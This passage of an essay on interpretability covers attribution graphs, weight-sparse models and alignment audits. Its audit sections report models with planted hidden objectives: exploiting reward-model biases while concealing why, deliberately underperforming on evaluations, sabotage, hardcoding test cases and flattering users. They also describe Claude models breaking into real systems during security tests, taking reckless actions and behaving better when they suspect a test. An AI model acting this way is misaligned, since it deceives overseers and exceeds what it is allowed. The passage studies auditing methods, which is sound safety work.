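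Checking each step automatically is more realistic. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* computes attribution graphs for the steps of a model's written reasoning and trains a classifier to recognise faulty steps from the graph's shape. The shape predicted errors well, but the signs of an error differed a lot between kinds of task. A classifier trained on arithmetic might therefore miss mistakes in other work, and an agent may do many kinds of work in one session.

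### How much of a model to explain

Researchers disagree about whether to solve these problems or work around them. In 2025, Olah and others at Anthropic still held that the goal was a circuit whose parts and connections mean the same thing on every input, but acknowledged that attribution graphs fall short of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people should not deploy very powerful systems without knowing how they work. He compared the aim to a brain scan, which can reveal a tumour without explaining how the brain works. He set Anthropic the target of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027, which is less demanding than explaining the model completely.

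Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also used to pursue full reverse engineering. In March 2025, Nanda's team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful requests, and gave its work on sparse autoencoders lower priority. By *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and colleagues had turned away from full reverse engineering. They now choose a concrete safety problem, try the simplest method first, and measure progress on a task that doesn't depend on whether an explanation sounds convincing.

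In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that large models are complex systems whose behaviour cannot be reduced to a few mechanisms that a person could follow. They also point to years of work on mechanistic interpretability with few practical results. They prefer a top-down approach, which finds and controls patterns of activity spread over many neurons without first working out what each part does.

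The argument from complexity is a stronger objection to explaining a whole model than to explaining a particular mistake, since an engineer can remove a link from graffiti to "freight car" without understanding how the model recognises beagles. Nanda's objection is harder to answer for debugging. Blurring the text in an image protected CLIP better than switching off its text heads did, and SpuFix repaired known wrong cues slightly better than a circuit did. However, the graph chose better features than simpler rules did for correcting colours in image generators, so tracing connections can pass Nanda's test.

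By October 2026, researchers connected with Anthropic were among those doubting the tools. Shabalin and Piotrowski, who worked there or on its fellowship programme, concluded that dictionaries may not be able to undo superposition among the neurons of a single layer. They remain cautiously optimistic about tracing features spread over several layers, starting from neurons. Olah's goal still stands, but their conclusion casts doubt on the parts that make up most of the recent circuits.

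### Training models to have small circuits

Another answer is to change the model instead of the method. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread a feature over many neurons.

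One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head then carries the type of the opening mark to the end of the text. People could follow this circuit connection by connection, much as Cammarata and colleagues had done with curves. Across a set of such tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

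The researchers estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability. Larger sparse models improved the balance between ability and clarity. But the researchers had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the models that companies deploy are thousands of times larger.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to make only the attention sparse in a model that has already been trained. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this with GPT-2 and compared attribution graphs before and after. The sparse version needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attention's influence in a graph. In one example, five heads carried information that more than forty had carried in the original. If the same worked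 for vision transformers, it would reduce the number of pairs and help supply the missing explanation of attention.

Retraining produces a different model, however, which is a problem for debugging. If an engineer wants to know why a deployed classifier labels a painted wall "freight car", a sparse version may make the same mistake for another reason, or not make it at all. Gao and colleagues tried to get around this by training a sparse model together with learned translations to and from the activity of an existing dense model, so that a change to a readable neuron in the sparse model could be carried over to the dense one. They describe the results as preliminary.

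## What circuit evidence adds to audits and trust

An auditor examines a model and tells other people what they can rely on. Suppose a classifier labelled a painted wall "freight car", and its developer has since switched off the graffiti feature. The auditor may want to claim that graffiti caused the mistake, that the repair removed the cause, or that the classifier has no other serious fault. Circuit evidence helps a lot in identifying the cause and somewhat in checking the repair, but it can rarely rule out other serious faults.

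### Why finding nothing proves so little

An auditor can test a claim about what caused a single mistake without understanding the rest of the model. If the claim is that graffiti led the model to answer "freight car", the auditor can suppress the connection from graffiti to "freight car" and compare the effect with that of suppressing other connections of similar strength.

A claim about a repair covers many more images. An auditor can use the circuit to confirm that the edit blocked the known route, but the same information may still affect the answer through another route, as apparently happened in the melanoma detector that Dreyer and colleagues pruned. So the auditor also has to test the repaired model on new images, and can use the circuit to help choose them.

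No number of good circuits can establish that the model has no other serious fault, because that claim covers every input the model might receive, and one bad circuit would refute it. Circuits traced from images of freight cars reveal little about how the model recognises ambulances, and a fault could also lie in an error node or in a feature that nobody has named.

A hypothetical example shows how lopsided this is. Of 1,000 models, 100 have a certain kind of hidden fault. An audit finds it in 15% of those 100 and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other 900.

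| Audit result | Faulty models | Sound models | Chance that the model is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a fault | 15 | 9 | 15/24 = 62.5% |
| Finds nothing | 85 | 891 | 85/976 = 8.7% |

A positive result raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 62.5%, while a negative one lowers it only to 8.7%. The auditor can also follow up a positive result with further experiments, which should expose most of the false alarms, but a negative result gives them nothing to follow up. For a negative result to lower the chance of a fault below 1%, the audit would have to catch more than 91% of faulty models.

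The numbers are invented, but a detection rate of 15% is close to what some recent audits achieved.

### The hidden-objective audit

Measuring how often auditors find a fault requires planting one, as researchers did with trojans in vision models. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted a hidden objective in a language model and challenged teams of researchers to find it. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

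Later audits reused this set-up with a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the variant acquired the objective. Its training text included documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the variant to act on 47 of them and to conceal why. To succeed, an auditor has to go beyond noticing behaviours such as adding chocolate and discover that the model knowingly exploits errors in reward models.

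In the earlier audits, successful interpretability tools used internal features mainly to help auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training documents behind it, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. However, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of October 2025, external auditors generally had only black-box access to models before release, meaning they could send prompts and read answers but could not inspect the model's internals.

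People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the task to AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. A single agent won 13% of the time and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning.

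The interpretability tool was a sparse autoencoder whose training text included the documents about the fictional study, which gave it a large advantage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that agents failed when they used an autoencoder trained without those documents, so the tool may have been an indirect way of searching the data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this advantage and tried a different tool, the natural language autoencoder. One language model turns the activations at a single token into a short text, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from that text. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. The text gives a readable description of what the model being studied represents at that token, but unlike a circuit, it doesn't show how the model arrived at that representation.

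Without access to the training data, agents with this tool found the hidden objective 12% to 15% of the time. Without the tool, they found it less than 3% of the time, even with a sparse autoencoder. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions such as "known reward model biases" in its activations. The tool helped agents connect the odd behaviours to a single cause, but it didn't help them find significantly more of those behaviours.

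A version of the tool trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor who had chosen that layer would have found no sign of the objective in a model known to have it.

### Audits with and without access to internals

A single hidden objective is a narrow basis for comparing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

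| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat plus many prefilled openings to the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat plus many samples of what the model expects a user to say | 53.2% |
| Chat plus many raw-text continuations | 58.0% |

The three best methods use no information about the audited model's internals. In each, a second language model writes a varied set of prompts, and the agent reads the audited model's responses. Tools that use internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but on the models with the strongest training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

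Sparse autoencoders had one clear success, with a model that was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. Agents found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat and 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, but in 15 of 16 with two of the black-box methods. Another model faked solutions to programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. The autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents still asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour.

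None of the tools traced circuits, so the benchmark doesn't measure what circuits would add. But the missed programming behaviour suggests a difficulty, since an agent that cannot turn a relevant feature into the right question may struggle even more with a graph of hundreds of features. Barez and colleagues likewise report that current tools for examining a model's internals don't clearly help auditing agents, and consider this an open challenge.

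Access to a model's internals should matter most when the model's explanations of its decisions are missing or false. *Pando* (Zhong et al., 2026) tested this by varying whether models explained their decisions faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. Prompting matched or beat every internal method when the explanations were faithful. Internal methods helped only when explanations were absent or misleading, and only if the methods isolated the features behind the decision.

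Deliberate concealment is harder still to detect. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could identify models that deliberately underperform on evaluations. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three normal ones. Linear probes for deception correctly flagged an underperforming model but also raised false alarms, because the red team had given some models harmless quirks such as overusing double negatives.

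In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of a model they had missed. They finished with two right out of five, below the 2.5 they would have averaged by tossing a coin.

An audit of much less secretive models had the opposite result. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign ones. One person correctly classified all five within two hours by reading transcripts that an automated agent had produced, without needing internal evidence. Even in this easy case, ruling out sabotage was harder than detecting it. The person was over 97% sure of each saboteur, but could only put the chance of sabotage below 50% for the benign models. One benign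 model had written a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, and the person could not determine what that meant in two hours.

All these faults were planted, which could bias the comparison in either direction. Narrow training can leave obvious traces inside a model, making internal tools look better than they would on a natural fault. It can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 19 published test models and found that the logit lens, a common internal tool, recovered planted behaviours better from models that had kept more of their general ability (rank correlation 0.76 with scores on a knowledge test). Poorly made test models may therefore make this tool look worse than it is. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether gains measured on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

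### How a developer has used internal evidence

Anthropic has published several cases in which it studied its own models using evidence from their internals. It first included mechanistic interpretability tools in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a few months later, produced two cases that show what such evidence can change.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied natural language autoencoders to five such conversations. In each one, the model represented the eventual language long before writing in it, which was consistent with treating the user as a native speaker of that language. This suggested that some training prompts might have been translated into English while their answers were left in the original language. The researchers could search the training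 data for such examples without needing a circuit, and they found them, confirming the cause.

The other case did use an attribution graph. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like deception. The graph showed features for "ends in 91" firing while the model was still reading the question. When the model wrote its answer, this earlier result outweighed the calculator's. The text descriptions of its activations mentioned deception only at the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. This distinction is useful to developers because a dishonest model needs a different fix from one that relies on its own arithmetic over a tool's.

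Internal evidence was weaker in a more serious investigation. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, and Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic at first concluded that the model believed this, but later withdrew that conclusion, mostly because of behavioural experiments. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence in isolation, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged the systems to be real for about 1% of its actions.

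The natural language autoencoder gave some support to the new view. Of 234 actions for which the model's written reasoning called the environment simulated, 44 had an autoencoder description suggesting it was real. A second tool found slightly more signs of uncertainty than in a control. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own, partly because the descriptions can be wrong. It trusts what the models wrote and their answers to follow-up questions more, because researchers have more experience with that kind of evidence.

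Anthropic knew of the general problem before release. It reported in the Mythos 5 system card that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that internal analyses indicated the model was aware of overstepping. Yet according to the September assessment, pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Evidence that the model could recognise a transgression was not enough to predict how far it would go in an untested situation. Nobody had tested it on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. Anthropic has since added such a test.

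Internal evidence can also show that a clean result deserves less confidence. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the natural language autoencoder found signs that Claude suspected it was being tested in 16% of cases, although Claude never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and less than 1% in real conversations. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. These percentages are rough, but they matter because Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* cites pre-release audits as evidence that its models are unlikely to sabotage the company.

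### Trust that the model deserves

Most people who use a classifier will never audit it. A doctor who uses one to assess a photograph of a mole has to decide whether to accept its answer. The doctor's trust is warranted if it matches the model's reliability, so that the doctor accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. An explanation can increase the doctor's trust without helping the doctor tell right answers from wrong ones.

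Suppose a model gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and its users see one of two invented explanations, or none:

| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Reassuring | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Revealing | 72 | 8 | 80 |

The revealing explanation is better than the reassuring one, because users who see it accept just as many right answers and ten fewer wrong ones. The reassuring explanation produces the most trust and would probably score higher on a questionnaire, so researchers need to count the right and wrong answers users accept separately.

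*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* studied how dermatologists respond to AI advice, though its main figures cover advice in general, not the effect of explanations. In 1,384 cases, the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the dermatologist switched to the right answer in only 139 (10%). In another 569 cases, the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487 (86%). The advice therefore corrected 139 answers and spoiled 82. These doctors mostly needed to trust the model more, and a warning against blind faith in AI would not have helped with that.

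Evidence on explanations is mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. In one of these, clinicians with explanations were better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But in three of the 11, clinicians sometimes relied on the AI too much, particularly when an explanation was very reassuring or time was short. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, another review, found that the most consistent influences were whether the AI was right and what clinicians already thought of AI, while explanations had less consistent effects.

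*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* tested heatmaps in a personnel-selection task. The heatmaps made people rely more on correct advice when they had enough time, but they didn't protect people from incorrect advice. This fits the earlier result from Adebayo and colleagues, whose participants grew only a little more cautious about faulty dog classifiers when they saw a heatmap.

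Circuits would probably be a poor explanation to show doctors directly. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* describes an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced over-reliance on AI only if they were simpler than the task itself, or if people had a financial reason to be careful. A trained researcher can spend an hour or more labelling one attribution graph, far longer than most doctors can spend on one image.

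An auditor could instead turn the circuit into a simple rule for the model's users. If a circuit and follow-up tests show that a skin-cancer model treats a ruler as a sign of melanoma, the clinic can tell its doctors to ignore the model whenever a ruler is in the picture, or to take another photograph without one. Doctors can follow this rule without understanding the circuit, and they learn when to distrust the model, which they wouldn't learn from a general assurance that experts had inspected it. To test whether the warning helps, researchers could give it to one group of doctors but not another, then compare how many of the model's right and wrong answers each group accepts, with and without rulers in the pictures.
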